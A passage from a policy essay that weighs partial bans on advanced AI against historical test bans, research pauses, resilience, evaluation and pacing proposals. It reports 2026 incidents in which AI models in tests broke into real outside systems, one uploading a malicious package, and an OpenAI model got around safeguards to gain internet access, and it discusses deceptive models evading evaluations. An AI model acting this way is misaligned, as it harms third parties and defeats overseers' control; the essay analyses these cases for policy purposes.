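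This bargain is stronger evidence of harm than the polls are, because the administration openly accepted more of the testing that stayed legal in exchange for less of the testing the treaty banned. Opponents of a superintelligence ban could demand a similar trade, such as faster permits for data centres. But Kennedy's promises do not show that the treaty prevented a full ban, which was almost certainly unattainable in 1963. A full ban would have needed Soviet agreement and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Khrushchev would not accept a single inspection, and Burr and Montford think the Joint Chiefs could have doomed even the partial treaty by testifying against it. The treaty more plausibly delayed a later full ban, by leaving governments under so little public pressure to reopen the talks.

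### The road to a full ban

Governments took another 33 years to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests. In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leadership agreed to cap the size of underground tests. According to the National Security Archive, President Carter, who took office in 1977, made the first serious attempt to revive a full ban, but it failed because of the Pentagon's doubts and the Cold War. In 1976 scientists from several countries had begun research on monitoring, and their work helped the later negotiations, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2013).

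The partial treaty also gave supporters of a full ban a legal way to pursue one. In 1988 some of its members proposed extending it to all environments, but the United States strongly opposed this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped testing, and countries negotiated a full ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

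That treaty is still not in force. All 44 listed countries with certain nuclear facilities must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* records only six tests between the end of 1998 and October 2025, all by North Korea. Voluntary restraint and the monitoring network built for the treaty have done most of what the treaty was meant to do.

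Historians have mixed views of the partial treaty. Lawrence Wittner, in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, accepts that it moved tests underground and weakened public pressure. He still calls it a turning point, because it showed that arms control was possible and many later treaties followed. That sequence suggests the treaty helped bring about the later ones, but the friendlier relations that produced it could have produced them too. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine.

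Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. But an American intelligence committee concluded in April 1964, in a report the National Security Archive has published, that the cost of testing underground would not deter a new nuclear power. The evidence best supports the view that the treaty reduced fallout but did not restrain the arms race, and that its effect on the spread of weapons is uncertain.

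### How AI differs from bomb tests

Atmospheric nuclear tests were very easy to detect because foreign aircraft could collect their debris thousands of kilometres away, without anyone's permission. A training run releases nothing that crosses a border, but inspectors could trace the chips it needs. Large training runs are therefore more like the underground tests of 1963, which governments could have policed fairly well if they had let inspectors in. Research on better methods is harder to detect than either.

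The signatories also had little reason to cheat, because they could develop nearly all the weapons they wanted by testing underground. Developers would have much more to gain from breaking a ban on superintelligence. A partial ban on AI could reduce the temptation by letting developers legally build most of what they want, but they could then use the permitted work to build the dangerous systems too.

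If the danger is superintelligence, countries outside a ban matter more than they did for nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fallout accumulates, so the world benefited when three countries stopped testing there, even though two others continued. A single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, even a joint American and Chinese pause would fail in a couple of years, when the next developer caught up.

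### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice paused part of their own field, and both pauses were much shorter. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The request covered experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Other genetic research continued.

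In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the paused research on recombinant DNA, with safety precautions matched to the estimated risk. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them in 1978 as the feared accidents did not occur. The pause gave biologists time to write better rules rather than distracting them from doing so.

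Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, but few laboratories had the skills to do the banned experiments, and a scientist who wanted credit for one had to publish it. A cheat would have gained a few months' lead and risked losing funding. The incentive to cheat grew once companies entered the field. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved DNA. The pause also did not stop secret government work. In 1974 the Soviet Union set up a large hidden programme that applied genetic engineering to biological weapons, and Western governments learned its true extent only after a defection in 1989.

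AI research was once like biology in 1974, with a small community that published nearly everything. The leading developers now keep many of their methods secret and compete for enormous profits, so conditions are much less favorable to a voluntary pause.

The second pause began in October 2014, when the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. It asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for proposals to make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials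 had written a stricter policy.

Officials could detect most of the covered work by reading grant applications, but predicting its results was harder. In 2016 NIH told EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit group that funded research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, that its project appeared to fall under the pause. NIH then accepted the group's argument that it did not, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. Officials enforcing a ban on dangerous AI traits would also find it hard to predict which projects would produce them.

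A laboratory that broke the funding pause would have risked its other grants, but scientists with private or foreign money could legally continue. Leading AI developers depend mostly on private investors, so a similar pause on federal funding would barely affect them.

### Pauses that end and pauses that harden

In 2023, Matthew Barnett cited both biological pauses in his case against a long AI pause. He divided moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lift and those that become indefinite bans. The two biological pauses belong to the first group, as does Singapore's pause on data centres. His second group includes bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes. He also cited Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually closed all its reactors.

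He also put the test ban in the second group, describing it as a 1958 moratorium that the 1963 treaty made permanent. The example fits badly because the moratorium collapsed two years before the treaty, and the treaty left out underground tests, which the moratorium had covered.

Matthew Barnett thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He expected a temporary pause to be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, and a deceptive one might pass every inspection. Fear of a compute overhang could also make politicians reluctant to end the pause, and people worried about their jobs might campaign to keep it.

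He worried more about what maintaining such a ban would require. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so even a ban that raised its price by 1,000 per cent might gain only about a decade. Any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. He concluded that keeping it in place for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, though he was unsure of this. He accepted that even a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

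The history only partly supports his first worry. Biologists' pauses ended because they wanted to resume their work and had new safety rules ready. Few scientists or companies wanted to clone people, so hardly anyone fought to lift that ban. AI companies would fight hard, which makes an accidental permanent ban less likely than the cloning example suggests. But industry opposition can fail, as it did in Germany, where utilities wanted to keep their reactors running and failed to prevent their closure. The March data-centre bill would last until Congress had met a long list of conditions, so it would be more likely than New York's one-year pause to become permanent by accident.

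A partial ban that became permanent would need less enforcement than an indefinite halt. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted more than 60 years without a world government to enforce it, mainly because its members could do without the tests it forbids.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, thinks people underestimate how often societies give up powerful technologies, because they forget the ones that nobody built. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for weapons that would spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year effort to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing.

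Few of these cases involved a ban, and Maas acknowledges that many are explained by cost, bureaucratic infighting or a belief that the technology would not work. They still show that governments sometimes give up a technology that looks strategically useful. He also thinks restraint was easier when a project was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI developers already earn billions from systems they are still improving, and several rival companies control the work. AI comes closest to meeting the condition of public dislike, at least where developers want to build data centres.

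## Whether partial bans are unnecessary

A ban could work as intended and still be unnecessary. Some critics consider a ban unnecessary because they think the danger is remote or that ordinary precautions can manage it. Others accept the danger but expect testing, inspections or export controls to reduce it as much as a ban would, with fewer drawbacks.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan, who estimated the effect of a state data-centre ban, and Sayash Kapoor argue that the danger is manageable. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and call it "normal" because they think it will remain a tool under human control. They say that keeping it so requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough.

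Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns how slowly organisations hand important decisions to new software. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had made. They think experiences like this make people demand more proof wherever mistakes have serious consequences, so an AI system would have to behave well in minor jobs before anyone gave it a major one. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

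A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception. Protections outside the model, such as financial controls and secure networks, would limit the damage if developers missed something.

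Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could settle whether the risk is real. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. No measurement could settle a 10 per cent forecast of nuclear war in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment is more like the asteroid, because research could show that the feared scenario is impossible for the systems people build. This is a good reason to fund the research. But if a mission to deflect an asteroid took ten years to prepare, people would start before the last measurement.

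### Resilience instead of restriction

They prefer a policy of resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It includes early-warning systems, reporting of AI incidents, better security for hospitals and power grids, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, points out that automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding security flaws, and that anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they had fuller access to their own systems than attackers did. The paper acknowledges that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

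They think policies to keep powerful AI scarce are brittle by comparison. If a government relies on scarcity, one leaked model or one cheaper training method could leave the public with no defence. Scarcity also concentrates the market, so a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it, and only employees of a few companies could study the most advanced systems.

Compute thresholds quickly become less effective, which supports this argument. However, most of the argument is about stopping an existing ability from spreading, while bans on superintelligence and self-improvement are meant to stop an ability from existing at all, which would leave no model to leak. Resilience is also a better defence against criminals with AI than against a system that can outwit the defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one group of measures they favour, including open release of models,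 could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course. Most of their other proposals are compatible with a partial ban.

They also object to bans on grounds of liberty, because they think a state should not restrict people because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the follow-up they list three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. A superintelligence ban passed by Congress clearly has the first feature and lacks the third. It has the second if the danger is that a terrorist will use a company's model, but not if the danger is that the company will lose control of its own system, since the company would then be directly responsible.

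### Jet engines in 1920

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, has compared restricting AI out of fear of superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody could have written sensible rules for jets then, because Frank Whittle did not patent his engine until 1930 and no jet aircraft flew until 1939. Engineers made jets safe by building them and studying what went wrong. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people, investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank and traced the crashes to metal fatigue.

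LeCun's comparison assumes that nobody has yet designed the dangerous kind of AI. He has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence needs. If he is right, limits on today's kind of training might not apply to the dangerous kind of AI. But unlike the propeller planes of 1920, which could not help to design a jet engine, current models already do part of the work of AI research and might help to find whatever is missing.

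The other difference is that an AI accident could be too severe to learn from. After the Comet crashes, investigators could examine the wreckage and the industry could change its designs. Developers can learn from small AI failures in the same way, but they could not learn from one that killed everybody or permanently ended human control.

### Models that broke into real systems

Several small failures came to light in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September, and described them in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real outside systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence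 that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that one of OpenAI's internal models got around security safeguards to gain internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI then delayed training its most powerful models.

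These incidents show that current models can break into some real systems when nobody intends them to. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, because these models did the damage while developers were still testing them. Approval required only before release would have come too late. The paperclip robot reveals its faults in a job where it can do little harm, but a model that is good at hacking can do real harm in its first test if someone has misconfigured the network.

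The incidents are much weaker evidence that catastrophe is likely. Anthropic's models were doing the kind of task their testers had set, and they had been told the targets were not real. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to keep going after people noticed it, find chips to run on and do enormous harm, and none of these models did so. It is also hard to estimate how often such incidents happen from a handful of them without knowing how many tests went normally. OpenAI's decision to stop and fix the problem is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

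### What the forecasts are worth

Experts disagree widely about the danger, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Among those asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 per cent. Others were asked only about cases caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The first question includes every case covered by the second, so its probability cannot be lower, which suggests that these numbers are not careful measurements of the risk.

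Narayanan and Kapoor expect this sort of result. They argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that neither exists for AI risk.

Forecasts of timing vary just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable as a result. The institute's panel answered in April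 and May, before the break-in disclosures and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

If very capable AI does not arrive until 2050, there is less reason to rush a badly drafted ban through Congress this winter. A ban could still be necessary, because agreeing on one may take decades. Governments took 33 years to get from the partial nuclear test ban to a full one. Even if very capable AI arrives early, it may not cause a catastrophe, because it might turn out to be easy to control.

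Officials still have to decide without a reliable probability of catastrophe. The earlier calculation suggested that a ban could be worthwhile even if that probability was about 0.1 per cent, provided the ban prevented the catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that a restriction might make catastrophe more likely by taking AI away from defenders. Suppose a ban costs C and changes the probability of catastrophe from p to q, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of L. The ban is worthwhile if (p − q)L is greater than C. If q is larger than p, a larger L makes the ban worse, so its supporters can't justify it by pointing to the size of the catastrophe.

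Whether a partial ban raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe depends on what it bans. A ban on any model that can find security flaws might well raise the risk from cyberattacks. A ban on AI systems building their successors without supervision seems less likely to increase the danger, unless it gave the lead to someone more reckless.

### Tests, inspectors and export controls

Other critics accept that the danger is serious but want different laws. In Asterisk, Nat Purser proposes giving a federal AI safety institute the power to conduct mandatory evaluations of frontier models, which would give it more authority than the government's current testing centre has. She also wants it to assess how people would use each model, since a model that is safe as a writing aid may be dangerous with access to a company's network.

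According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to test their models and to publish both a summary of the results and a framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks. Anthropic would also require developers to report regularly on their overall risk and to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can see more than it publishes. They can check whether its safeguards work as it describes and study models it has not released. Parekh (2026), who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside banks. METR had such access during its stay at Anthropic, but Anthropic still redacted much of what METR found. Even with access, evaluators cannot stop a company's work unless they have legal powers.

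Purser, Narayanan and Kapoor all support legal protection for whistleblowers, as does MIRI, which agrees with them on little else. An employee may know that a company is hiding a dangerous result that no inspector would think to ask about. But protecting that employee reduces the danger only if someone with authority acts on what they report.

Export controls on chips slow foreign developers but not American ones. Narayanan and Kapoor consider them a modest measure but a weak way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because freely available models are at most months behind the leading ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tighter controls and backs three bills on the subject, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Controls could replace a domestic ban only if foreign developers were the main danger. For anyone worried about what an American company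 might build, they can only supplement a ban.

### Europe's powers over models

The European Union has gone beyond gathering information. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

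Officials may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December because their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such tests.

If those lawyers are right, the Commission has strong power over what companies sell but little over what they do in their own laboratories. Even without the exemption, a company in California could keep a model off the European market and still use it to build the next one. But the threat of losing European customers would matter to a company that needs their money to pay for its research.

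### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks Congress to slow the leading companies down. Under his plan, the companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Every frontier company would also have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

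If the government found an unacceptable risk, it could then use a defined administrative process to block a release, a training run or internal use. Parekh thinks this comes close to a "license to train". Amodei proposes that an agency stop models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. He prefers this to a limit on research computing because it rewards companies for making their models safer. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and the agency could make that wait much longer. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules could still face lawsuits.

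Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed the main training of its next models from November until at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, but Parekh notes that they name nobody to enforce these limits.

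The waiting period would probably gain only months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, where he works. The model suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model and get a similar result for superintelligence. The gain is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, as they would under Jeremy Howard's rule. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

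A tighter limit could do more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power for research to make AI more capable, with auditors checking how they use the rest. It estimates that this would gain about a year if it began in January 2027. All these figures depend on closely related models with large uncertainties, so their agreement does not independently confirm them.

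Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about whether a few months would be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei claims the same about much stronger systems without arguing for it. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement.

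### Bans that wait for evidence

Amodei opposes a pause, but his plan would let officials forbid a training run. The table compares his proposals and the other measures with two of the bans discussed earlier.

| Measure | What it could stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests and published results | Nothing directly | Never |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Never |
| EU powers | Sales in Europe | After the Commission decides to act |
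| Amodei's power to block | Training, internal use and release | When officials find an unacceptable risk |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Automatically, for 60 to 90 days or longer |
| Ban RSI's cap | Large companies' use of stronger models for research | Always |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Development, possession, funding and deployment | Always |

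Many people who call a ban unnecessary therefore want a conditional one that applies only if evidence of danger appears. A conditional ban has few downsides if the danger never arrives, and people who disagree about the danger can support it for different reasons. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that would do no harm if their assumptions proved wrong, though a power to block training is more drastic than anything they recommend.

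Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under Amodei's proposal, the government would have to find that a model poses an unacceptable risk. Anthony Aguirre's rule, which Gary Marcus preferred to the Sanders and Casar bill, would require the developer to show that a powerful system is safe. If tests are inconclusive, training goes ahead under Amodei's rule and stops under Aguirre's. Inconclusive tests are likely, so this choice could matter more than whether the law is called a ban.

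No developer can yet supply the proof that Aguirre's rule requires, so the rule would amount to a ban if an agency enforced it strictly. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects that commercial pressure would instead lead to companies carrying on much as before, with official approval.

### Tests that miss the danger

A conditional ban also fails if the tests miss dangerous models. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or testers may not find the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability. Suppose each test catches a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and developers submit ten dangerous models over a few years. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching all ten is about 35 per cent. If the errors all come from one shared blind spot, there is a 90 per cent chance of catching all ten and a 10 per cent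 chance of missing all ten.

Westover compares waiting for evidence to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. If AI progress doubles in speed, advances that used to take a year will happen during a six-month administrative process. Regulators could allow for this by setting the trigger much earlier, but that would stop more harmless models. Drafters of a fixed ban on superintelligence face the same problem when they choose a safety margin.

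Governments may also be slow to act on a clear warning. More than four months will have passed between Anthropic's first disclosure and the start of any formal EU investigation, which is only a first step. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. This inaction also weakens their own case for resilience, which requires many agencies to do many things competently. Congress would have to pass either kind of ban and officials would have to enforce it, but a conditional ban also needs an agency to act before it takes effect, when a company has billions of dollars at stake and its lawyers are ready.

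Legislators could reduce the second problem by making more of the triggers automatic. Amodei's waiting period would start whenever a company finished a significantly better model, although someone would have to judge which models qualified. Congress could also require a company to stop training its most powerful models whenever one of them escaped a test environment, and to resume only with an agency's approval. In September, OpenAI voluntarily stopped such training after an escape. A legal rule would put the burden of delay on the company that wanted to continue, but it would also give companies a reason to hide escapes, so it would depend on evaluators and whistleblowers to report them.

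## Whether partial bans distract from other measures

Congress could pass a partial ban as well as mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and protection for whistleblowers, since a country can have all of them at once. People who call the bans a distraction doubt that it would. Their argument has four premises:

1. Public attention and political effort are scarce.
2. A partial ban draws on the attention and effort that better measures need.
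3. Those measures could pass if the ban did not get in their way.
4. The ban itself achieves little.

The objection that partial bans distract from other measures holds only if all four conditions are met. A ban cannot displace a law that Congress was never going to pass, and a ban that works well may be worth more than whatever it displaces. Suppose a better law would be worth V and would pass with probability p without a campaign for the ban and q with one. If the ban would be worth W and has probability b of passing, the campaign does net harm when (p − q)V is greater than bW.

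Suppose a campaign for a partial ban lowers the chance of passing a better law from 40 per cent to 35 per cent. If the ban has a 10 per cent chance of passing, it must be worth at least half as much as the better law to justify the campaign. If the better law had only a 2 per cent chance to begin with, a ban worth a fifth as much would be enough, even if the campaign reduced that chance to zero. If the campaign makes the better law more likely to pass, it is not a distraction. Nobody has measured the better law's chances with or without a campaign for any AI ban, so the evidence is indirect.

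### Credit for the easier law

Masley gives the most detailed account of how a data-centre ban could crowd out better measures. He thinks voters may pay AI so little attention that a politician can satisfy them by doing almost anything about it. A politician who had passed a moratorium, or only called for one, would already have the credit. The next one to propose rules for frontier models would be asking for a second AI law, which may look unnecessary. Masley also worries that if voters see a data-centre ban as the tough position on AI companies, regulating the models themselves may look like a favour to the industry. He is unsure about this and accepts that the public might get both a ban and model regulation.

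Behavioural scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities found a similar effect in climate policy. In six experiments published in 2019, they asked people whether they would adopt a carbon tax. Some could also adopt a "nudge", a rule enrolling households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The nudge would cost people very little but cut emissions much less than the tax. People could choose both, yet support for the tax usually fell when the nudge was available or when people considered it first.

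| Comparison | People | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with the same description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat stressing the tax's costs | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, green nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs stressed, retirement-savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of the questions varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
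| Same, graduates of a public-policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |

The two repeats fell short of statistical significance, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. A nudge about retirement savings had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. A weak policy seems to reduce support for a stronger one when both address the same problem.

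Like the nudge, a data-centre moratorium may seem to cost a voter nothing, since the company and the construction workers bear most of the loss. But people liked the nudge because it was painless, and a ban is usually the more drastic option. If the same psychology applies to AI, mild measures might reduce support for a ban instead. A voter who hears that companies must test their models could decide that a ban is unnecessary. The choices were also hypothetical and took a few minutes, while Congress takes months over a bill and hears from lobbyists throughout.

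In the last experiment in the series, 60 per cent of people supported the tax after considering the nudge. When the researchers also explained how little the nudge would reduce emissions, 72 per cent supported the tax, and support for the nudge hardly changed. This is encouraging for campaigners who want both kinds of law. A politician could apparently say that a data-centre moratorium will not make AI safe and lose little support for it.

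No published study appears to measure whether some AI policies crowd out others. Researchers could easily test this by asking some people whether they support mandatory testing of frontier models, and asking others the same question after they have considered a data-centre ban.

### Is there a fixed supply of worry?

The AI experiments closest to this question tested an older claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some people headlines about existential risk, others headlines about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group no headlines.

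The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

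According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Arvind Narayanan responded to the paper by admitting he had been wrong to make the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks the argument also fails for campaign groups, because people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts since the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, even though they mostly avoid working together.

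This evidence only partly answers Masley. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and someone can worry about two dangers but campaign for a law on only one. They also tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, whereas Masley fears that a local grievance will displace concern about advanced AI. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), adds that their result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

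Research on climate change suggests that concern about a serious problem is hard to dislodge. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites other evidence that worry about the climate, online discussion of it and attention to news about it all fell during the pandemic. A pandemic disrupts nearly everybody's life, so if even its effect on concern about the climate is in dispute, a county's quarrel over a data centre probably has little effect on concern about AI.

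The federal data-centre bill has taken up hardly any of Congress's limited time. In July, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reported that the bill had gained relatively little traction there. Most of the activity was local, and at least 100 localities had approved moratoriums. Counties do not regulate frontier models, so the time their commissioners spend on zoning rules does not come at the expense of regulating those models.

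Partial bans could distract state legislatures from other measures, because these legislatures have the power to regulate AI developers. At least 15 states had considered pauses by July. New York has both a pause and a law on frontier models, but it passed the law first, so it is not a test of whether a ban makes such a law harder to pass.

Even if laws on frontier AI stalled wherever moratoriums spread, the moratoriums might not be the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the older claim that talk of extinction fuels investment in AI and so distracts from present harms. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Likewise, a well-funded industry lobby might defeat a testing law, and angry residents might then seek a moratorium because the local data center is the only thing left for them to fight.

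### Bad arguments and party loyalty

A data-centre ban might also make later laws harder to pass by damaging AI safety's reputation. When Sanders announced the moratorium in March, one critic who wants an international treaty against superintelligence warned that people would take it as an environmental complaint, whatever Sanders meant. Anyone who later proposed limits on computing power would have to overcome that association. The critic also expected opponents to present the moratorium as proof that AI regulation is left-wing environmentalism in disguise. In Asterisk, Nat Purser similarly worries that a bill led by progressives could make safety a left-wing issue just when it needs support from both parties.

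Some of the environmental claims are wrong. One widely repeated figure is that data centres have raised electricity bills by 267 per cent. Masley traces it to the wholesale price at a single point on the grid, near a closed nuclear plant in New York. He thinks safety campaigners should correct even the false claims that help them, because they are already asking people to believe surprising things about AI. He also complains that people who think every chatbot query is a shocking waste tend to decide that AI is useless, and then don't take its dangers seriously.

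Polls mostly support his view that the opposition is about the buildings. In March, 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain why in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and about as many mentioned economic costs. Masley calculates from Gallup's categories that between 14 and 27 per cent mentioned AI, depending on how much two of the categories overlap.

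*The American people really hate data centers* instead argues that the polls reflect distrust of AI, technology companies and big money, and that people then seize on water or noise as a reason to object. Masley replies that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since about the release of ChatGPT, while support for data centres has fallen sharply. In August 2025 a poll by the news site Heatmap found voters evenly split on having one nearby. By May 2026 only 21 per cent were in favour and 71 per cent were against. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that the share of people who think data centres raise bills and deplete water jumped between January and July.

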